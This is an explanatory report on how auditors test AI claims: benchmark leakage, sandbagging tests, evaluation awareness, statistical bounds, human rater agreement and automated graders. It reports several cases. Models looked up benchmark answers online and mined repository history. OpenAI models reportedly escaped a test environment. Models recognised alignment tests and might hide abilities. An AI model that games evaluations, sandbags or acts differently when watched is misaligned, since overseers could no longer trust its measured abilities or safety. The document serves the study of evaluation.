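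The institute recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. Irregular, which worked with the institute on the shorter tasks, proposed a second measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt cost $10 and one in ten worked, each success would cost about $100. A criminal could easily afford that, even though a 10% success rate could look reassuring in a report.

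### Leaked answers, broken tasks and refusals

Public benchmarks let anyone inspect the questions and compare scores across models. But a model that hasn't seen the answers in training may still look them up during the test. Scale AI, which evaluates models, found some doing this through internet search. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of bug fixing, found that models were searching a project's version history for information about later changes to the code.

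Private questions reduce this risk, but outsiders can't check their quality. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST started in 2026 to test models on data they haven't seen. The programme followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face.

Broken tasks usually make a model look worse. A necessary file may be missing, or the scoring may require a detail that the instructions never mention. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and a model solves 81 of the other 90, it scores 81% despite solving 90% of the solvable tasks. OpenAI considers such faults common enough to be a standard risk. NAAIMES recommends looking for such faults by reading the records of failed runs, which takes human time. It also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a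 faulty or compressed copy of the model can perform worse than the original.

The meaning of a refusal depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that safeguards hold, a refusal to write an attack program is a success. In a test of hacking ability, a refusal gives the auditor little information, so when the near-final version of GPT-5.5 refused requests from CAISI's experts, they switched to a version that refused less. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many results were affected by refusals. Refusals can be hard to count in some languages. Vij and colleagues found that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where such refusals would seem impolite.

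### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to fail on purpose. The model learned from the context that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. In otherwise similar counterfactual runs, it had no such incentive.

GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on three tests that gave it an incentive to do so. It answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the first, which rewarded a score below 50%, and all of them on the other two. However, in 52% of the samples from the first test's sandbagging condition, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the counterfactuals. In some samples it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

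The difference between 52% and zero suggests that the incentive made the model recognize the test. A model inclined to hide its abilities might well answer honestly if it suspected that its honesty was being tested. The 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness are somewhat reassuring, because the model would have answered about 99.2% of them correctly even if they contained every wrong answer. But that calculation can't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down.

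Apollo found no sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar test. The model voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card cautions that the newer model may notice tests less often or reveal less of what it notices. The earlier card gave 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests, so these rates probably depend on the version and the mix of tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to notice a test, it often misunderstood the test. In one sandbagging assessment, it was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

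Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and had 12 models classify them. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The measurement depends on the question, because questions that drew out one model's awareness could work little better than chance on another. The models also tended to judge conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with other assistants, so a careless mixture of transcripts could change the ranking.

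A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Anthropic, which looked inside a model for patterns linked to recognising a test. It found them in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and under 1% of real conversations. A score on that benchmark may therefore reflect a state the model is rarely in when it talks to customers.

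How much this matters depends on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. The experiment in which researchers edited o3's reasoning suggests it can. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of several open models. It also cites work in which researchers changed models' awareness directly, and the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. An auditor therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness.

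*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results were unreliable. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR wrote that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

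### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor runs 300 trials and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is just under 1%. At any higher failure rate, a clean test would be less than 5% likely, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives almost the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

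A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of not appearing in a test of 300 conversations. A service with a million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

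How much a test result tells an auditor depends on which failure rates are being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests. Suppose the auditor thinks failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. A test with no failures would lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 44%, while a single failure would raise it to about 61%. For more common faults, a clean result can be the stronger evidence. Between rates of 1% and 0.5%, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, because an auditor would expect several failures at the worse rate.

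Kaur also shows that a test that is better at separating safe models from unsafe ones can provide as much evidence as a much larger test. If an attack method breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence for the 1-in-2,000 rate over the 1-in-1,000 rate. An attack method that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate.

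All these calculations assume independent trials that resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials, and if a model behaves well because it recognises the test, more of the same trials won't reveal the problem. The report also has to give the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* points out that a published failure rate of 0% doesn't even establish that there were no failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

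The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how accurately people or programs score the answers. If they miss half of the failures, 300 answers with no recorded failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

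## How human assessors score a model's answers

Human assessors will miss some faults and flag some answers that are fine, for example when they judge whether a paragraph about chest pain could mislead a patient. When faults are rare, the false alarms can distort the measured failure rate more than the misses do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are seriously wrong, and an assessor catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the 990 good ones. The auditor would then count about 58 failures and report a rate of almost 6%, when the true rate is 1%. Rechecking the flagged answers would remove most of the false alarms, but finding the two missed faults would require rechecking the answers the assessor didn't flag.

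One of the largest audits scored by hand examined how AI assistants answer questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, recruited 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, so that journalists could compare the answer with their newsroom's reporting. The 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 answers to optional local ones.

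### Writing and testing the rubric

The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a view that the cited source hadn't expressed. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Careful journalists can disagree over whether a wrong date is materially misleading, so the organisers gave the assessors examples of "some" and "significant" issues for every question. They also told the assessors to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that no assistant lost marks because the facts changed later.

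Alongside the results, the EBU published a toolkit with a much more detailed list of faults, including false claims about whether a source is available, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and an over-confident tone. A more detailed list leaves less for assessors to decide themselves, which should make their scores more consistent. But it takes longer to apply, and assessors may ignore a fault that isn't on it. The journalists could describe significant problems in their own words, which helped to catch faults that weren't on the list.

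Breaking one large judgement into many small ones also reduces guesswork. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes this approach for systems that search documents and write answers with citations. The organisers extract key pieces of information, called nuggets, from the relevant documents and see which of them an answer covers, though someone still has to decide which nuggets matter. The organisers also check each sentence against the document it cites.

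Assessors may also need a reference answer. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wrote its own benchmark answers before scoring chatbots. *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study covering 15 countries, divided the work between two groups of experts. One group wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic, and the other used it as a guide while scoring the chatbots. The experts who wrote the texts therefore couldn't mark a chatbot down for departing from their own wording. An omission in a reference text could still affect every score that relied on it.

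A pilot shows where the rubric is unclear. In the health chatbot example, the doctors argued about correct answers that omitted an important warning. If they settle the rule on 20 trial answers, the auditor won't have to rescore earlier answers because the argument came up halfway through the real ones. The amount of practice varies. The two assessors in *DR-Arena* (2026), a study of AI research agents, trained on five trial cases. The language teachers who graded Arabic sentences by reading difficulty for *A Large and Balanced Corpus for Fine-grained Arabic Readability Assessment* (2025) went through three pilot rounds.

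### Choosing assessors and hiding the model's name

The best-informed assessors often have a stake in the result. The EBU's journalists knew the stories well, but they worked for organisations that assistants misquote, and the EBU warns that AI answers may be drawing readers away from news sites. A panel with no stake would probably have missed more errors. An auditor who wants assessors to be both knowledgeable and independent can recruit experts from outside the affected industry, or pair insiders with outsiders and compare their scores. *DR-Arena* used two computer science undergraduates, who may know enough to judge reports on general topics but wouldn't know enough to judge medical advice.

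Assessors shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, because their opinion of the company could influence the score. The EBU's organisers removed the assistants' names, but length and layout can still identify a model. The Swedish broadcaster SVT noticed that Copilot gave the shortest answers of the four, and a journalist who used Copilot at work might well have recognised them.

Assessors should also work without seeing each other's scores, at least at first, since a junior doctor who sees that a professor passed an answer may hesitate to flag it. It also helps if they don't know the developer's claim, because someone who has read that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful may start hunting for the exceptions or stop checking for harm.

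### Pass/fail, graded scales and side-by-side preference

Pass/fail scoring suits a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 100 answers could cause serious harm". Assessors apply a single threshold, and the auditor can count the failures. But the count doesn't distinguish an answer that only just fails from one that could kill someone.

A graded scale records how serious an answer's issues are and leaves the auditor to decide how to summarise the grades. In the EBU audit, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, while 81% had an issue of some kind, and either figure could serve as the headline. Averaging the grades would treat the step from "no issues" to "some issues" as equal to the step from "some" to "significant", though only the second involves materially misleading anyone.

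In a preference test, assessors see answers side by side and choose the best. The *DR-Arena* assessors compared the outputs of three versions of a system in random order, without knowing which was which, and had to pick one. People often find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on its own, and comparisons can reveal small differences, so they are useful for supporting a claim that one model is better than another. They can't show that a model is safe, because assessors choose the best answer even when all the answers are dangerous.

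A forced choice produces a winner even when the assessors see no real difference. If they prefer model B in 55 of 100 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for B's share is about 45% to 64%, so the result doesn't establish that B is better.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two assessors give the same score. If two assessors score the same 200 answers and give the same score to 150 of them, their percentage agreement is 75%.

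| | Second assessor flags | Second assessor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor flags | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| First assessor passes | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

They agree on 50 + 110 = 160 answers, or 80%. They would have agreed on some of these even if they had flagged answers at random. The first flags 37.5% of the answers and the second 32.5%, so by chance both would flag 0.375 × 0.325 = 12.2% and both would pass 0.625 × 0.675 = 42.2%. Chance agreement is therefore 54.4%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

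κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a widely used 1977 scale, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though they admitted the divisions were arbitrary.

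When faults are rare, kappa can fall even as agreement rises. Suppose both assessors flag the same 4 of the 200 answers, both pass 184, and each flags 6 that the other passes. They now agree on 188 answers, or 94%. But each flags only 5% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37. Agreement has risen by 14 percentage points, while kappa has fallen by a third.

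Both numbers are correct. The assessors agreed about the plainly good answers, which make up most of the sample, but each flagged 10 answers, and only 4 of those were flagged by both. Similarly, the two doctors in the chatbot example agreed on 98% of the replies, but their kappa was only 0.51.

When there are few faults, a few answers can also change kappa sharply. If the second assessor changed her mind about three of the answers that only the first had flagged, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.59. Readers can see this if an audit report gives the four counts rather than kappa alone.

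Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox. *COBIAS* (2024), a study of tests for biased language models, encountered it when three assessors judged whether the context that a language model suggested adding to a sentence was relevant. One assessor said yes 95.8% of the time, far more often than the others. The researchers interviewed the assessors and concluded that they had applied different rules. Two wanted material details, while the third cared only whether the wording was correct. The researchers then added two assessors from human-computer interaction because the original three had all come from computer science.

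Cohen's kappa compares two assessors who have scored the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two assessors and missing scores. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a graded scale, it can count a split between "no issues" and "significant issues" as a larger disagreement than one between "no issues" and "some issues". Alpha gives 0.56 and 0.37 for the two examples above, the same as kappa, so it doesn't solve the rare-fault problem.

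None of these statistics shows whether the assessors are right. Two doctors who learned the same outdated advice can agree perfectly and both pass a dangerous answer.

### Settling disagreements and reporting the result

The rule for settling disagreements between assessors can change the result more than the choice of statistic. An auditor could count an answer as bad only if both assessors flagged it, or if either did. In the first example, these rules give failure rates of 25% and 45%. In the rare-fault example, they give 2% and 8%, so a developer's claim of "under 5%" would hold only under the first rule.

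When two assessors disagree, many auditors ask a third person to decide, as in the chatbot example. A third assessor who sees only disputed answers knows that each one is borderline, so it is better to mix in some that the first two agreed on. The two assessors can also discuss the case. That works well when one has misread a fact, but a confident or senior colleague may win an argument without being right. The auditor should calculate the agreement before any discussion, because afterwards it will look close to perfect.

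In the EBU study, project teams at each broadcaster checked every significant issue to see whether the journalist had supported it with evidence and classified it correctly. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist if necessary. A central team then checked the data again. These checks should have removed many false alarms. The EBU describes no equivalent check for missed faults in answers that the journalists had passed, so the true rate of significant issues may be higher than 45%. The method appendix also gives no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how often two journalists would have rated the same answer alike.

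Having two people score everything is expensive. The Arabic readability project measured agreement on about 9% of the 90,000 sentences it labelled, which is reasonable when every label is common. But a small random sample may include no examples of a rare fault for assessors to disagree about. If 9 of 600 answers are harmful, a random sample of 60 has nearly a 40% chance of including none of them. A second assessor should score every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

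To let readers check the work, a report should give the rubric, the number and background of the assessors, how closely they agreed before discussion, the rule for settling disputes, and the counts behind the percentages. The EBU published its counts for each assistant, and they show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking.

### What the journalists found

Sourcing was the biggest problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). The first two columns below are the EBU's own figures, and the third comes from its published counts.

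| Assistant | At least one significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue on the general accuracy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant on the headline measure, but journalists found the fewest serious errors in its answers when they rated general accuracy. The headline measure counts an answer as bad if it fails on any criterion, and Gemini often gave no direct source or one that didn't support the claim. Sourcing matters to readers who want to check answers, but ranking the assistants on accuracy alone would give a different order.

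The results also varied widely between broadcasters. Each set of about 120 answers came from one broadcaster in one language, and the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%. If every set had the same underlying rate of 45%, chance would rarely move a result by more than about 9 percentage points, so something else must have caused most of the spread.

The EBU suggests several causes, including the supply of news in each language, the assistants' ability in that language and how broadcasters' websites are set up. It also acknowledges that the journalists may have interpreted the scale differently, despite their briefing. The design can't separate these causes, because each broadcaster's journalists scored only the answers to their own prompts. If the journalists at the four broadcasters that worked in English had all scored the same answers, the organisers could have measured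 how much stricter one newsroom was than another.

The comparison over time has a similar weakness. At the BBC, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one, but part of that improvement may come from the questions. The organisers had to choose them further in advance this time, so the questions covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

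When the EBU (2025) released the results, it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still using the 2025 figures in its calls for AI companies to answer for the accuracy of news (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The closest thing to a follow-up is a Polish replication from January 2026 by the readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, which found similar results to the international study (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026). The EBU's percentages describe the assistants of mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced.

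### How NewsGuard counts false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gives its assessors a narrower question. It tests chatbots with prompts from its own catalogue of claims it has already established to be false, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Assessors mainly have to decide whether the chatbot repeated the claim, so they should agree more often than when they judge whether an answer has enough context.

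NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for May 2026 covered 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and 10 false claims then spreading online. Its public summary doesn't give the overall rate at which the chatbots repeated false claims, and readers have to fill in a form to get the report. In the January edition, which had the same design, NewsGuard found that the rate was more than 28%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 35% for 10 leading tools in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

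These figures don't measure how often chatbots get the news wrong in ordinary use, because every prompt concerns a falsehood that NewsGuard selected. Ten claims are also too few to rank chatbots reliably. If a chatbot repeated 3 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its underlying rate would be about 11% to 60%.

The auditor in the health example counted refusals as safe, but *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), NewsGuard's audit of chatbots in seven languages, counted both false claims and non-responses as failures. On that measure, the chatbots failed more than 50% of the time in Russian and Chinese. According to Axios, companies changed their chatbots to decline less often between August 2024 and August 2025. Suppose a chatbot declines 25 of 100 prompts and repeats a false claim in 15, then after an update declines none and repeats a false claim in 30. Its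 false-claim rate has doubled, but its failure rate has fallen from 40% to 30%.

Chatbots have done better when assessors chose other questions. In August 2026, NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had pushed since December 2025. The chatbots handled them "surprisingly well", according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), although some of the AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.

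Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no model repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some gave outdated figures or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The fact checkers scored the repeated answers by hand, so they could catch a chatbot changing its answer from one day to the next. NewsGuard's yes-or-no question about a known falsehood wouldn't pick up most of these faults.

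### Testers and annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot

The US standards institute NIST has people score whole conversations in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST tested them on three harmless tasks that stand in for riskier ones. In TV Spoilers, the application must discuss a series without revealing the plot, much as it would have to protect private information. Meal Planner tests whether it respects a user's dietary needs. Pathfinder tests whether it confidently invents facts about travel.

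Each application went through three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, human testers tried to make it break its rules, and in field testing they used it as ordinary customers would. The testers then filled in questionnaires about their experience, and assessors, whom NIST calls annotators, judged the transcripts. NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Four of them did the risk assessments, about 240 each.

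The annotators' main question was whether the application had violated a guardrail, either by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. Of the 741 judgements on this question, 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 111 were "unable to determine". NIST also published a calibrated set of 267 yes-or-no judgements, 49 of which found a violation. Excluding the undecided judgements, the violation rate was 29% in the uncalibrated set and 18% in the calibrated one.

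The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so we can't attribute the whole difference to calibration. But if the definition of a violation is still unsettled, an 11-point gap can appear without any change in the applications. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei describes calibration as part of a cycle in which annotators train, apply the scheme and give feedback on it, and a second reviewer then checks the quality of their work.

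NIST combines the annotators' judgements and the testers' questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10, and has published examples for three applications. In field testing, the travel application scored 3.06 from the annotators and 1.67 from the testers, and the meal planner scored 3.56 and 2.03. For the TV application, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58 from the annotators. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps don't reflect disagreement alone. They may also depend on how easily testers notice a problem. A traveller may not notice a wrong bus route until the day of the trip, whereas someone who has just read how a series ends notices at once.

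In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three testing scores. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing, so its overall score was 6.30. An average would have been 4.16. Taking the highest score makes sense if the aim is to avoid overlooking a risk, but it lets a single bad category decide the result. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring, does not rank the models because the pilot didn't yet account for uncertainty in the measurements. In September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

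### What shifts an assessor's scores

An assessor's expertise affects which faults they can see. Copilot told Radio-Canada that US tariffs matched those of America's trading partners and took subsidies and taxes into account. The journalist who scored this answer recognised it as the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected. A reader without that background might have found it clear and helpful.

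Assessors also need time to check answers carefully against their sources. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. An assessor who merely confirmed that both numbers appeared in the source would have passed the answer.

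**Culture and language** affect which answers people accept. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive", because readers might take this as the broadcaster's view. A newsroom with different rules on impartiality might have accepted the word. A native speaker can judge tone better than someone reading a translation, but using different assessors for each language makes the results harder to compare across languages, as the EBU found.

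**Fatigue** can make assessors miss faults or change their standards without noticing. The EBU's 271 journalists averaged about 11 answers each, so fatigue was probably a minor problem there. It is a greater risk for an annotator judging 240 conversations. Auditors can limit its effects with shorter sessions and by giving each assessor the answers in a different random order, so that one model's answers don't all come at the end of the day. Repeating a few earlier answers shows whether an assessor still gives them the same score.

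**Disturbing material** can harm the people who read it. Auditors who test safeguards may need someone to judge descriptions of torture or child abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said such work had damaged their mental health. Assessors may also become used to the material and start passing answers that would have shocked them in the first week. Limits on hours, advance warnings, counselling and the right to skip an item help. But if the most sensitive assessors skip the worst answers, the scores for those answers will come from the people least troubled by them, so the auditor should record who skipped what.

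Long or confident answers can earn higher scores than they deserve. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found in 2023 that people noticed fewer factual errors in text that sounded more assertive. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may be better. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, compared with around 10% for the other assistants, and SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. Some of those answers did omit important facts. An auditor can check for a bias towards length by having assessors score each claim separately, or by comparing answers of similar length.

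### Error or a real difference in values

Some disagreements have a right answer that people can look up, such as whether a minister or the president made a statement. Other disagreements remain after everyone has checked the facts. Two people can know exactly what a joke means and still disagree about whether it is offensive.

The EBU's journalists were less certain when the question was less factual. They chose "don't know" for 1.5% of answers when judging accuracy and 4.5% when judging whether the answer separated opinion from fact. Assessors' own beliefs can also affect their scores. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that more conservative assessors were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Better training wouldn't necessarily remove such a difference, and an auditor who took the majority view would be adopting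 one group's standard without saying so.

To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, an auditor can clarify the rubric, show the assessors the evidence and ask them to score the disputed answers again. If they then agree, the cause was probably a mistake or an unclear rule, as in *COBIAS*. If they still disagree, and each assessor gives the same scores a week later, they more likely differ in their values.

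An average can hide disagreement between groups of assessors. Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot's joke about a religious minority, and 70 find it harmless. If the panel includes 20 members of that minority and 18 of them find the joke offensive, the majority verdict is a poor guide to how the chatbot treats them. Reporting the minority's ratings alongside the overall result would show this, though the auditor would need enough people from each group for the percentages to be reliable.

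If the developer's claim still requires a single number, the auditor has to choose whose judgement defines harm. For medical harm she can reasonably defer to doctors, because patients and doctors mostly want the same outcome. No group has similar authority over whether an answer is offensive or politically slanted. For offensiveness, she could report that 2% of answers offended most of the panel and 9% offended at least a quarter of it, and leave the developer to explain which figure its claim referred to.

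## How automated graders are checked against people

To be 95% confident that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies, an auditor must check about 30,000 replies and find no fault. A doctor taking two minutes per reply would spend 1,000 hours reading them. Auditors therefore leave most of the scoring to automated graders, usually language models, and have people score a sample to find out how often the graders are wrong.

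AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. An agent's transcript records every action and can take far longer to check than a chatbot's reply. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes about 1,000 runs. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each transcript would need 500 hours.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Human review and language-model graders were the most common ways of scoring, and testers used each for 13 or 14 of the 17 organisations. The foundation concluded that human-only scoring doesn't scale and that model graders need careful design and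 checking by people. It didn't ask to see the test results, so the pilot shows what testers do but not how accurate their graders were. Singapore made the scheme permanent in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### Building a grader and testing it

A language-model grader is a model given a prompt that contains the rubric, the answer or transcript to score, a short list of possible verdicts, and sometimes a reference answer. For the health chatbot, the auditor would give the model the doctors' definition of serious harm and a few replies the doctors had already scored, and ask for "harmful" or "not harmful" with a reason.

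Small choices in a grader's prompt can cause errors. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The prompt told the graders to decide whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and then how the agent had handled it. The graders classified one task as benign even though it told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The French participants tried a prompt that left out the question about malice and added one about whether any of the agent's tool calls had failed.

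People check an automated grader by scoring a sample of the same material. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools, three experts independently scored 100 runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. They had the same information as the grader, including its prompts and a record of the agent's changes to a database, so any disagreement came from judgement rather than differences in information.

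A random sample may contain few of the cases that a grader gets wrong. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, used several graders as a committee. Its sample combined 119 runs drawn at random with 100 on which the committee had disagreed. Such a sample finds more errors for the same human effort, but an auditor has to weight the two parts before estimating error rates. Otherwise the hard cases would make the grader look worse than it is on ordinary runs.

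### Correcting for known errors

Suppose a grader flags 12% of the chatbot's answers as harmful. On the sample that people scored, it flagged 80% of the harmful answers (its sensitivity) and passed 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). The 12% is a mixture of faults it caught and good answers it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

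Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9.3%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 would be harmful. The grader would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120 flagged answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to correct the results of medical screening tests.

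The 9.3% estimate can be much less precise than it looks. If the human sample contained 100 harmless answers and the grader passed 95 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity runs from about 89% to 98%. Putting those limits into the formula gives true rates of about 1% and 13%. With 1,000 harmless answers in the sample, the range for the true rate narrows to about 7% to 11%.

If the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate, the correction formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used a model to decide whether comments from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false-alarm rate was about 3.2%. Whenever it judged a smaller share of pairs similar than that, the researchers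 set the corrected rate to zero. In a safety audit, such a zero would mean only that the faults were too rare for the grader to measure.

Scores that aren't corrected for the grader's errors also understate the differences between models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, considered a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of models above that. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, and one that is right half the time would score 60%, so a 45-point gap would look like 27 points.

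The correction works badly for weak graders because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. That divisor is 0.75 in the worked example, but it is 0.1 for a grader with sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.5, so every percentage point of sampling error in the observed rate becomes ten points in the corrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when an auditor compares two models but has people check the grader on only one shared sample. Suppose 10% of each model's answers are harmful, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers from either model. It catches 80% of the first model's harmful answers but only 50% of the second's, because the second model uses reassuring language in them. The grader would then flag 9.5% of the second model's answers. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates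 gives an estimate of 6%, so the second model appears much safer than the first even though both are equally harmful. To avoid this error, people need to score a sample from each model.

### When the human labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and they treat the outcome as the truth. If the people are wrong, the corrected result will include their errors.

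Suppose a perfect grader checks 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and flags exactly those 100. The doctors who check the grader miss 20 harmful answers and make no other mistakes, so they label 80 answers harmful and 920 harmless. Measured against their labels, the grader has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 97.8%, because it appears to have flagged 20 harmless answers. The correction formula then lowers the rate of harmful answers from the true 10% to 8%, the rate the doctors would have reported by themselves.

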